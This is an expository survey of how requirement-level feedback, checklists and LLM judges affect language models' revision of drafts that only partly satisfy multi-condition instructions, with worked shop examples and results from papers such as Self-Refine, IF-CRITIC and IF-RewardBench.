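# Feedback on Partially Satisfied Instructions and Whether It Helps Language Models Correct Themselves

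## Partially satisfied instructions and the dispute over self-correction

Instructions to a language model often contain several conditions, and the model's first draft tends to satisfy only some of them. One remedy is to tell the model in plain language which conditions the draft meets and which it misses, and then ask for a revision. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about when such revision improves a text, and especially about whether the model can supply the criticism itself.

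Take a small case. A shop asks a model to describe a phone in exactly 20 words and two sentences, to mention battery life, to use no exclamation mark, and to make "today" the last word. Suppose the model returns this:

> This phone takes sharp photos even in very low light. Its battery life of two full days suits long trips away from home.

The opening sentence has 10 words and the other has 13, which makes 23.

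| Requirement | What the draft has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 words | 23 words | violated |
| Two sentences | two sentences | met |
| Mentions battery life | "battery life of two full days" | met |
| No exclamation mark | none | met |
| Last word is "today" | last word is "home" | violated |

Each row is a *requirement*, a condition that a reader can judge separately from the others (many papers call it a "constraint"). The five together form the *checklist*. The *judge* compares the draft with the checklist and can be a person, a word-counting program or another language model. An instruction is *partially satisfied* when the draft meets at least one requirement and violates at least one, as here. *Feedback* is the judge's report to the model, such as "The draft has 23 words and needs 20. The last word should be 'today'. Keep everything else." The *reviser* is the model that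 rewrites the draft after reading the report, usually the model that wrote the draft.

Even here the revision can go wrong. The easiest way to end on "today" is to add a third sentence, "Order yours today." That fixes the last word, but it raises the word count to 26 and breaks the two-sentence requirement, so the text still meets three of the five requirements. A better revision replaces the second sentence with a 10-word one, "Its battery life covers two full days, so order today." The text then meets all five requirements.

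### Two ways to score a draft

The phone draft scores 60% if every requirement counts equally, and zero if only complete success counts. Over a large set of drafts, the *requirement satisfaction rate* is the share of all requirements that the drafts meet, and the *full satisfaction rate* is the share of drafts that meet every one of their requirements. For m drafts with k requirements each, let s(i, j) be 1 if draft i meets requirement j and 0 if it does not. Then:

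- requirement satisfaction rate = (1/mk) × the sum of s(i, j) over all drafts and requirements
- full satisfaction rate = (1/m) × the sum, over all drafts, of the product s(i, 1) × s(i, 2) × … × s(i, k)

The names vary from paper to paper. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) has "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy for the same pair.

One missed requirement makes the whole product zero, so the share of drafts that meet every requirement can be much lower than the share of individual requirements met. If a model meets each of ten requirements independently with probability 0.95, it meets all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and fails about four drafts in ten. To meet all ten in 95% of drafts, it would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

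By the same arithmetic, the chance of missing exactly one requirement is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.32, so nearly four in five failed drafts miss only one. A reviser that knew which requirement was missed could fix that fault and leave the rest of the draft alone. This is the simplest argument for *requirement-level feedback*, a report that gives a verdict on individual requirements.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap in 14 models, using conversations that carried an average of 6.8 requirements about matters such as tone, persona and scope. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the share of tasks on which a model met all of them ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. (If each requirement were met independently at the 90.6% rate, a model would meet all 6.8 about 51% of the time. The real figures are higher, partly because some tasks are short and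 some models are better than average.) As checklists grew longer, the rate for individual requirements stayed between 84% and 93%, but full satisfaction fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three requirements to 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the assumption that requirements fail independently. The study used programs to check 15 models' responses to prompts with one to twelve requirements, and measured how often 601 pairs of requirement types failed together. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together, the average was 0.067. The strongest links, at around 0.5, were between requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a draft with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both a sentence-count requirement and an acrostic. GPT-5.5,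 the best of the 15, met 79.8% of requirements and satisfied 64.2% of prompts in full, while Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% and satisfied only 12.4%. Many of these requirements are contrived (palindromes, hidden messages, banned letters), so the rates themselves are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, but the gap between requirements met and prompts fully satisfied carries over.

### Where the criticism comes from

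*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024), a survey, divides correction into three roles: a model that writes, a critic that diagnoses problems, and a refiner that fixes them. One model can fill all three roles, so the survey distinguishes self-feedback from external feedback, which comes from other models, tools or reference works.

In the phone example, a program that counts the words and reports "23, not 20" gives outside feedback. If the shop only writes "check your draft against the instruction and fix any problems", the model has to find its own faults. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this *intrinsic self-correction*. The two are easy to confuse. A loop that lets a model keep revising and stops it as soon as the answer is right uses outside knowledge of the right answer, even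 though the model never reads any criticism. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) concludes that an improvement that relies on outside feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

### The dispute

The optimistic case came first, in March 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran a single model through a loop of prompts. The model first writes a draft. A feedback prompt then has it criticize the draft by pointing to specific phrases and proposing a specific change, and a refinement prompt has it improve the draft using that criticism. Criticism and refinement alternate for up to four rounds, and each refinement prompt includes the earlier drafts and comments. The method needs no retraining, only a few worked examples in each prompt.

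Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), the loop raised scores by about 20 points on average, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-4's dialogue replies went from 25.4 to 74.6 on a preference measure, while its score on school mathematics moved from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed the flat result in mathematics to a failure to detect errors, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. They also tested whether the extra attempts alone could explain the gains elsewhere. People compared the refined output with four fresh drafts from ChatGPT and still preferred the refined output.

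One of the seven tasks resembles an instruction with many requirements. The model must write coherent text that uses 20 to 30 given words, and the feedback step lists the words that are missing. ChatGPT's coverage score rose from 44 to 67 and GPT-4's from 15 to 45. Even the prompts contain a feedback error. The refinement prompt shows the model how to revise in response to feedback, and in one of its worked examples the word list includes "animal" and the final sentence is about a cowboy who catches a horse with a lasso. The feedback wrongly lists the missing words as "None", although one round earlier it had correctly listed "animal" as missing from a nearly identical sentence.

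In October 2023 Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the opposing case. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier papers had reported gains on the same tests, but Huang and colleagues could reproduce them only by using the correct answers to decide when to stop. This raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the correct answers, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot reliably judge their own reasoning.

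They also went back to the word-list task from *Self-Refine*. They noticed that the opening prompt didn't clearly require the text to include *all* the words, and that this requirement came from the feedback. So they added it to the opening prompt and ran the loop again.

| Opening prompt | Run by | First draft | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Madaan and colleagues | 44.0 | 67.0 |
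| Original | Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| States that all words must appear | Huang and colleagues | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One clear sentence in the initial prompt improved the output more than six further calls to the model did, and running the self-correction loop after that made the output worse. This seriously weakens the case for self-correction on the word-list task, but it does not address the other six tasks. Huang and colleagues also accept that self-correction may work for style or safety, where a model can assess its own output.

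Newer models have not overturned the negative finding on reasoning. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to five reasoning tasks. Mean accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o but fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. On one arithmetic puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38% of cases and a wrong answer to a correct one in 5%. These results warrant some caution because Self-Refine was a competitor to the paper's own method, but their direction matches the 2023 result.

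The reasoning experiments don't show whether models can correct their responses to an instruction like the one about the phone. A mathematics answer is right or wrong as a whole, and the question doesn't describe what the right answer looks like. The phone instruction, however, states every criterion, and a few lines of code can check most of them. A model that cannot spot a flaw in its own proof might still notice that its last word is "home". It might also fail to check its response correctly, since models are known to be bad at counting words.

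The word-list task comes closer, but its 20 to 30 requirements are all of one kind, and adding a missing word rarely conflicts with the others the way adding "today" conflicts with a word limit. Coverage is also a net figure. Its fall from 81.8 to 75.1 shows that the revisions lost more required words than they gained, but not whether the model misread its draft or read it correctly and then dropped words while rewriting. *Self-Refine* has a milder example of such losses in its acronym task, where the model scored each proposal on several qualities. Over four rounds, one acronym's total went from 11 to 17, back to 12 and up to 17 again, as its scores for spelling and pronunciation rose and fell.

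In neither paper's word-list experiment was the model given a correct list of the missing words. Later work suggests that such feedback matters a good deal. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback exists, whereas on the checklist tasks of *RefineBench* (2025) even leading models could not effectively refine their own answers.

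The disagreement therefore breaks up into questions that need separate evidence.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematics solutions. In 33% of them, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. In only 6% was the feedback good but applied incorrectly by the refiner. If that pattern held for instructions with many requirements, better judging would prevent most failed revisions.

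*Self-Refine* found that whether a detailed description of a problem helped more than a bare notice that something was wrong depended on the task. When the goal was to reverse the sentiment of a review, specific feedback scored 43.2, generic feedback 31.2 and no feedback 0. For speeding up programs, the scores barely differed, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

Models do not always act on correct feedback. Vicuna-13B, a small model that Madaan and colleagues also tried, often repeated its draft unchanged even when they supplied the feedback themselves. The problem may not be limited to weaker models. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept their wrong answers after reading targeted critiques written with access to the correct ones.

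## Splitting an instruction into requirements that can be checked

The phone instruction was easy to split because each of its five conditions had its own phrase, but real requests are messier. In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found 1,055 requirements in 302 instructions from a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, about 3.5 per instruction. Only 6.3% of the requirements matched one of the 25 types in IFEval, a popular test whose conditions a program can check. The others included requests to write like Taylor Swift and to get past an AI detector. Someone has to turn such requests into a checklist, and any mistakes in the checklist will also appear in the feedback.

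### From a request to a checklist

Suppose the shop from the phone example gives a model this job:

> Answer the email below. Apologise, and offer a refund or a replacement. If the customer bought the phone more than 30 days ago, offer a free repair instead. Give our returns address, 14 Mill Road, on a line of its own at the end. Use fewer than 100 words.

In the email, a customer complains about a faulty screen on a phone she bought six weeks ago.

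The splitter, whether a person or a model, begins by setting aside whatever is not a requirement. The *task* is to answer the email. The email itself is *context*, material that the model needs for the task. Ferraz and colleagues found that GPT-4 split instructions more reliably into task, context and requirements than into task and requirements alone. Here the context also settles the condition, since six weeks is more than 30 days. Each remaining requirement becomes a question with a yes-or-no answer:

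| | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the reply apologise? | |
| 2 | Does it offer a free repair? | |
| 3 | Does it avoid offering a refund or a replacement? | |
| 4 | Does it give the address 14 Mill Road? | |
| 5 | Is the address on a line of its own at the end? | 4 |
| 6 | Does the reply have fewer than 100 words? | |

Carelessly splitting the instruction clause by clause might produce the questions "Does the reply offer a refund or a replacement?" and "Does it offer a free repair?" A correct reply would then fail the refund question, and the feedback would lead the reviser to add an offer that the shop had ruled out. If one question instead covers both the repair and the address, a draft that offers the repair but omits the address gets only a "no", and the reviser can't tell which part to keep.

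The words "and" and "or" are only a rough guide to where to split an instruction. The splitting prompt in *CIFE* (2025), a test of instruction-following in programming, has the example "Raise ValueError if input is None or if it's an empty list." This correctly becomes two requirements, because the program must raise the error in both cases. "Offer a refund or a replacement" can't be split that way, because either offer is enough.

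Duplicates are also a problem, because a repeated requirement counts twice in the score and appears twice in the feedback. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) has its splitter copy each requirement word for word and use no part of the instruction twice. This also discourages the splitter from inventing requirements, but a copied phrase can lose its meaning. For example, a judge can't apply "Offer a free repair instead" without knowing what the repair replaces.

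Each item in the list can be rewritten so that it stands alone. For example, the guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reject "Mentions the capital city of Canada" in favour of an item that names Ottawa. Alternatively, the judge can be given the whole instruction along with the list, as in the annotation guidelines of *IF-RewardBench* (2026). Rewriting makes items easier to check but gives whoever splits the instruction more room for error, so keeping the original instruction in view is sensible either way.

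### How fine to split

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) defines an atomic item as one that contains exactly one requirement that can fail independently. Row 5 of the shop's checklist doesn't fit this definition, because an address on its own line at the top of the reply would meet half of the row's requirements. A strict splitter would divide the row again.

Splitting an instruction finely allows more specific feedback, since a judge can only report faults that the checklist lists separately. Improving the judge's accuracy is a weaker reason to split. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) warns that judges given a compound question tend to focus on its most prominent part. To judge coding agents' work, it replaced one broad question about correctness with three criteria, covering the specification, the output format and signs of errors. Judges were 75.2% to 76.4% accurate with any one criterion and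 78.3% with all three. The gain is small, and some of it may come from averaging more judgments.

Fine splitting can also make judging worse. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that broke an answer into separate claims with judges that applied a single detailed rubric to the whole answer. On one set of questions, the single rubric was more accurate for all four judge models, by 7.25 to 15.5 points, though on another dataset splitting did at least as well. The judges checked answers against reference material, so the result may not carry over to instructions. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, suggests a mechanism that could carry over. A judge that looks at fragments may overlook something missing from the whole, so a reply could pass all six of the shop's questions without ever mentioning the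 faulty screen.

In practice, people split instructions at an intermediate level of detail. The splitting prompt in IF-CRITIC calls for items that are "neither too fine nor too coarse". One of the worked examples that Ferraz and colleagues gave GPT-4 splits a request for a blog post answering 11 questions about toasters into eight requirements. It merges, for instance, the question of where one brand makes its appliances with the question of whether it makes them in China.

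How finely an instruction is split also affects the score. If every item counts equally, dividing one requirement in two doubles its weight. *TOWER* (2024) arranges the questions in a tree and uses the tree to weight them, while the splitting prompt in *From Structure to Validity* forbids weights and treats every item as necessary. Weights matter less for feedback, because the reviser should fix every violation if it can. They help when two requirements conflict, for example when a full apology would take the shop's reply past 100 words.

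### Conditions and dependencies

Many early checklists treated requirements as a flat list. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) described how requirements combine and built a test, ComplexBench, around these combinations. In an *And* instruction, all the requirements apply at once. A *Chain* is a series of tasks that the model must do in order. In a *Selection*, a condition determines which branch the model must follow. These structures can be nested inside one another. In a sample of 600 real requests, they found that everyday requests were mostly simple, while professional ones included more branches and nesting.

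ComplexBench has a strict scoring rule for dependent questions. Let r(q) be 1 if the answer to question q is yes and 0 if it is no. The adjusted result is:

r′(q) = r(q) × the product of r(p) over every question p on which q depends

A model that takes the wrong branch therefore fails every question about the right one. With this rule, automatic comparisons of two responses agreed with human preferences 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% without it and 51.2% for a single score out of ten. GPT-4 scored 0.881 on *And* instructions but about 0.77 on *Chain* and *Selection*. Part of that drop comes from the rule itself, which counts one early mistake as several failures.

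Whether to apply such a rule depends on what the checklist is for. One instruction in *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews followed by a two-sentence summary. Three of its eight checklist questions are about the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. A draft with perfect reviews and no summary scores five out of eight under InFoBench's convention, where missing material earns a "no". A prompt in IF-CRITIC instead counts a requirement as followed if the judge's explanation finds it irrelevant to the response. If a judge found the questions about the absent summary's length and content irrelevant, the same draft would score seven. The reviser has only one fault to fix, so a good report would be "add a two-sentence summary of the main points" rather than a list of three violations.

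Conditions raise a further problem when they depend on what the model writes in its draft. In one of IF-CRITIC's training instructions, two students eat at a restaurant and one suggests a film. The film must be a kung fu film if the model makes the restaurant Chinese, or an animated film if the model makes it a sushi restaurant. Unlike with the shop's email, the splitter can't choose which condition applies in advance, so the question has to include the condition.

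A model can also choose the right branch by luck. In ComplexBench's two-branch instructions, the writers made the first branch correct about 70% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote groups of versions with different conditions and also measured how often a model got every version in a group right. For instructions with nested branches, GPT-4 did so in only 14.9% of groups.

### Who writes the checklist

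In FollowBench, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built instructions up one requirement at a time instead of splitting finished ones. They started from a request such as "Recommend 5 films to me", narrowed it to Chinese films, then to Chinese films from before 1990, adding up to five requirements. The judge saw each stage, so it could work out what had changed. For InFoBench, a few months later, Qin and colleagues had subject experts write 500 instructions and 2,250 yes-or-no questions, and a second expert had to agree that each question was clear and covered only one requirement. They wanted such questions because evaluators often disagreed about responses that met only part of an instruction. Evaluators agreed more when they answered separate questions than when they gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

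Having experts write a checklist for every request is too slow and expensive. In October 2024 Cook and colleagues published TICK, a method in which a language model writes each instruction's checklist as yes-or-no questions. Models now write most of these checklists. Test builders can still avoid having to split an instruction by adding the requirements themselves, as Xu and colleagues do when they build a ComplexIF conversation. They keep a task only if a strong model can meet all of its requirements, which also removes contradictory lists.

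Early automatic splits often needed correction. Ferraz and colleagues had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of GPT-4's splits of their 302 instructions, even though they told reviewers to change as little as possible. Reviewers looked for requirements that were missing, invented, redundant or combined with others, and for any that made no sense on their own.

IF-CRITIC reports far better figures. Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write checklists, and then trained a smaller model on them. They inspected 1,000 of the smaller model's outputs and found that 99.29% of the requirements were correct and 97.50% of the checklists had no errors. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but the tasks also differ, since copying phrases out of an instruction is easier than rewriting them as requirements that stand alone. Wen and colleagues also selected their instructions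 for quality, using a scoring prompt that marks down unclear requests, which are the hardest to split.

The 99.29% figure covers only requirements that the model generated, so it doesn't account for any the model left out. The figure for whole checklists can account for these, but only if the inspector rereads the instruction and notices what is missing. Inspecting items one by one also doesn't show whether two judges would interpret them the same way, or whether the list has lost a dependency between requirements.

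A requirement can be faithful to the instruction and still be useless because no draft could violate it. In another of the worked examples from Ferraz and colleagues, a user says it "would be cool" if a rap had a catchy chorus, and the resulting item says that the song "may" have one. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, deals with this by labelling each of its 642 requirements with an operator that separates "prefer" and "allow" from "require" and "forbid".

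### Criteria that the instruction never states

Checklists often include requirements the user didn't state. Some are reasonable assumptions. ComplexBench has questions about whether a response is helpful and factually correct, and FollowBench counts background facts as requirements, so advice on working from home should change if the user mentions a small child. Other requirements come from the grader's own idea of a good answer.

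Such additions can decide the result. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared two checklists for judging reports, one written by hand and one generated by a model. Across several judge models, the handwritten list passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports and the generated list passed at most 4.2%. Judges with no list did no better. They passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a finding, because nobody had asked them to check for completeness.

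Criteria for grading or training may also be hard on purpose. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation* recommend, as a rule of thumb, that the model fail half the items. This helps separate good models from bad ones but makes the share of items met a poor measure of how well a model followed the user's request.

If the shop's reply omits the returns address, feedback points out a failure to follow the instruction. But if the grader also expected a discount voucher, which the user didn't request, "offer a voucher" is a new instruction. Adding either item would raise the reply's score, but only adding the address would be a correction. Huang and colleagues objected to the word-list experiment for this reason. A checklist should therefore mark which items the user stated, and an experiment on self-correction should include any others in the opening prompt.

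### Requirements that a draft meets by accident

A model can also meet criteria it has never seen. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of producing long instructions, in which a model reads an existing article and writes the requirements that might have led to it. Each instruction had a main task and a list of 39 requirements. Some lists came from a single article, and others contained only requirements that two similar articles both met. GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote an article from the main task alone.

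This blind article met 53.4% of the two-article requirements for news, 60.5% for stories and 54.1% for blogs. It met 23.4%, 30.1% and 18.9% of the single-article requirements, in the same order. Requirements common to two articles are more general, and some are almost trivial to meet, such as "Include detailed accounts of the middle portion of events". The quota of 39 probably also encourages padding.

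The blind article changes how the scores of models that did see the list should be read. These are the results for news:

| Source of the requirements | Blind article | Llama-3 8B with the list | GPT-5 Mini with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 23.4% | 50.7% | 89.7% |
| Two articles | 53.4% | 57.9% | 95.1% |

Llama-3 8B seems to do better on the two-article requirements, but it scores only 4.5 points higher on them than an article whose writer never saw them, compared with 27.3 points higher on the single-article ones. These margins are rough because that article came from a different and probably stronger writer. Even so, a score of 58% may reflect very little instruction-following.

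So a count of partial success needs a baseline. The same model can write a draft from the bare task to show which requirements it already meets. Harness-IF similarly labels whether a requirement matches what the model would do anyway. Sharma and colleagues used their blind article to find the easy requirements and replace them with harder ones, after which GPT-5 Mini's score on the two-article news lists fell from 95.1% to 78.2%. In a revision loop, the easy requirements should stay on the checklist because a revision can still break them, but meeting them shouldn't count as evidence that the model followed the instruction.

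Sharma and colleagues also tested how deeply an article met its requirements, by cutting it to a quarter of its length and checking which requirements the summary still met. On average, summaries of news articles kept only 28.4% of the requirements that the full articles had met, compared with 63.1% for blogs. They read the losses as a sign of superficial compliance, but length explains some of them. When they asked GPT-5 Mini to write a news article at the shorter length from the start, it met 41.5% of the two-article requirements, barely more than the 38.5% that its summaries met. Llama-3 8B met 21.3% when writing at the shorter length and only 6.9% in its summaries, so superficial compliance is a more convincing explanation for that model.

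## Judging which requirements a draft meets

Once the checklist is finished, a judge has to check the draft against it. For the shop's email, the judge has to decide whether the reply apologises, offers a free repair and has fewer than 100 words. A program can count the words, but recognising an apology requires a judge that can understand the text.

### Programs, models and hybrids

A *code checker* is an ordinary program that tests one requirement. The checkers in the IFEval benchmark cover response length, keywords and output format, and the later IFBench adds more types. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that such checks are reproducible and easy to run on a large scale.

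They are also literal. A program that searched the shop's reply for the word "refund" would fail a reply that says "we can't offer a refund after 30 days", although that is what the shop wants. A search for "sorry" would pass "sorry, but this is your own fault". A sensible division of the email checklist would be:

| Requirement | Judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 words | program | counting is exact |
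| Gives the address 14 Mill Road | program | the text is fixed, though "14 Mill Rd" would fail |
| Address on its own line at the end | program | depends only on line breaks |
| Apologises | model or person | an apology can take many forms |
| Offers a free repair | model or person | so can an offer |
| Doesn't offer a refund or replacement | model or person | must tell an offer from a refusal |

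A language model could judge all six, but it would sometimes get the first three wrong. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 68.7% of requirements about quantities and 61.3% of those about order, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, was right on 88.6% and 89.3%. On *IF-RewardBench*, judges generally did better on numerical and format requirements than on those about style or social situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. Code is still the better choice for counting because it gets the count right, but there is no equivalent for tone.

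Even a program that counts words has to be run on the right part of the response. If a model prefaces the shop's 20-word phone description with "Here is your description:", a program that counts the whole response finds 24 words and reports a violation. ComplexBench has a language model copy out the relevant passage first, then runs the program on the copy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Ask, Fail, Repeat* that this works badly for long outputs. When the model had to copy out many items, such as 150 sentences, its accuracy dropped, mainly because it made things up.

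In Meeseeks, Wang and colleagues' own test, the model writes a short Python function that extracts the passage, for example by taking everything between a report's title and its closing note. The program runs that function on the response and applies the counting rule to the extracted text. If the function fails, the model copies the passage out as before. Requirements without a counting rule go straight to a model judge. For one report of about 2,000 words, writing the function took 98 tokens, compared with 2,754 for copying the passage. On the Meeseeks data, end-to-end accuracy rose from 78.7% to 98.4%. But Wang and colleagues had removed every subjective requirement from those 700 or so Chinese prompts, so the figure can't be extended to requirements such as "apologise".

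Other hybrids divide the checklist between programs and model judges. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs where it can and GPT-4o-mini for semantic, business and legal requirements. On 250 responses, the model's agreement with expert annotators was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between the two experts. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also make sure that no model judges its own writing, because models tend to favour their own output. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judge each other's responses, a safeguard that isn't available when a model corrects itself without outside help.

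### Why accuracy misleads

Ferraz and colleagues built a test set called EvalJudge to find out whether a judge could replace human annotators. It has 982 requirements from 294 real instructions, each with a response from one of two small models. The responses met 81.4% of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would be 81.4% accurate but find no faults.

A better measure looks only at the violations. *Precision* is the share of flagged requirements that the draft really violates, and *recall* is the share of violations that the judge flags. The F1 score combines them:

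F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. These are some of the F1 scores for violations on EvalJudge, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Judge | F1 for violations |
|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 0.0 |
| Marks everything as violated | 31.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, best prompt | 10.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, best prompt | 21.9 |
| GPT-4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning before each verdict | 65.5 |
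| Crowd workers, second group | 66.9 |
| Crowd workers, first group | 75.9 |

Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Mistral all did worse than a judge that rejects everything. Training Mistral on GPT-4 Turbo's reasoning raised its score to 39.5, which is still poor.

People found the task hard too. The two groups of crowd workers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers set the correct answers, taking a second look at the 28.3% of cases where the crowd workers and the GPT-4 models did not all agree. Some of any judge's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what a requirement meant.

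A small calculation shows what such scores mean for feedback. Suppose that a draft meets eight of ten requirements, and that a judge catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of the requirements that a draft meets. On average it flags 1.2 of the two violations and 0.4 of the eight met requirements. Its accuracy is 88%, its precision is 75% and its F1 for violations is about 0.67. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is:

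0.6² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.36 × 0.66 ≈ 0.24

So a judge with 88% accuracy gives the reviser an entirely correct report about 24% of the time. In about 34% of reports, it flags at least one requirement that the draft already meets. In about 11% it flags nothing at all, and a revision loop would stop with both faults still in the text. (If the errors cluster in a few difficult drafts, more of the reports will be fully correct.)

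For this draft, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would make 42% of reports fully correct, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would make only 33% correct. False alarms matter more as the draft improves. When a draft meets all ten requirements, a judge with a 5% false alarm rate wrongly flags at least one 40% of the time. A reviser that follows the report will then change something that was right.

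### How good current judges are

Newer models are much better than those tested on EvalJudge, but they have the same weakness. For *IF-RewardBench*, people annotated 6,011 responses to 842 instructions and marked 74.6% of the requirements as followed. A separate group of people then did the models' task to provide a human baseline.

| Judge | F1 for met requirements | F1 for violations |
|---|---|---|
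| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 |

The models differ by 0.07 on met requirements but by 0.43 on violations. Judges also did worse when an instruction had more requirements and when a stronger model had written the response. This is a problem for feedback because the few faults left in a good draft are likely to be the hardest to spot. Stronger models have come out since this test, so today's best judges may score higher.

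*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly how accuracy can mislead. Its test has 653 requirements labelled "yes", "partial" or "no", and 555 of the labels are "yes", so always answering "yes" would be 85.0% accurate. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning reached only 82.8%, which is lower than always answering "yes", but it had the best average F1 across the three labels, at 0.637 against 0.598 for Gemini. Always answering "yes" would have an average F1 of about 0.31.

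Judges are also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same requirements with random sampling on. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave differing verdicts on 14.7% of requirements, compared with 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning and 24.2% for the small Qwen3.5-4B. Even with sampling off, rearranging the judge's prompt changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of verdicts. A new layout was about as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one.

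Taking a majority vote over several runs helps a little. On *IF-RewardBench*, the correlation between GLM-4.6's judgments and the human ranking of responses rose from 0.422 to 0.484 with five votes, and more votes did not raise it further.

For RubricEval, Pan and colleagues started with requirements on which four judge models disagreed when each answered a whole checklist at once. If the four agreed when they judged a requirement on its own, it went into the easy set. Otherwise, two reasoning models read the judges' explanations, and the requirement went into the hard set if both reached the same verdict. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and violated requirements, was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set, where guessing would give 50%. On the hard set, Gemini-3-Pro scored 83.0% and o3 scored 84.8%, but o3 was one of the two models whose verdicts set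 the labels.

These error rates aren't typical, because the selection left out everything on which the judges agreed from the start. The labels aren't fully reliable either, since people who checked 160 of them agreed with 85.0%. But the failures come from ordinary responses, whereas *SEQUOR* (2026) tests judges on pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a requirement and one written to violate it. Labels for such pairs take little work to produce, but a deliberate violation is probably easier to notice than an accidental one.

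### A critic trained for the job

Most of the judges above are general models prompted to judge. IF-CRITIC, whose checklist generator appeared in the previous section, is trained to judge requirements. It takes the instruction, the response and the checklist, and produces one critique with a short explanation and a verdict for each requirement, so it provides written feedback as well as scores. Wen and colleagues also use its verdicts as rewards for training other models.

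To produce training data, they collected 55,000 instructions and had two models answer each one. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote five critiques of every response. Four stages of filtering followed:

1. Two other models, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B, checked whether each explanation was correct and whether it matched its verdict. Any failure ruled out that critique of the requirement, which removed 11.3% of the data.
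2. For length requirements, Qwen2.5-72B extracted the relevant passage, a Python script counted it, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique using the count.
3. The surviving critiques voted on the verdict for each requirement. If fewer than 75% agreed, the requirement was dropped.
4. Among the explanations that supported the winning verdict, the one most similar to the others was kept.

Wen and colleagues then inspected critiques covering 353 requirements and found that 96.03% of the verdicts and 92.35% of the explanations were completely correct. A judge can therefore be right that a draft fails a requirement but give the reviser a wrong reason.

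The critic is Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model. Wen and colleagues first trained it to imitate the filtered critiques. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. A critique usually has several correct verdicts and perhaps one wrong one, so training on pairs of unrelated critiques would reward or punish many irrelevant differences.

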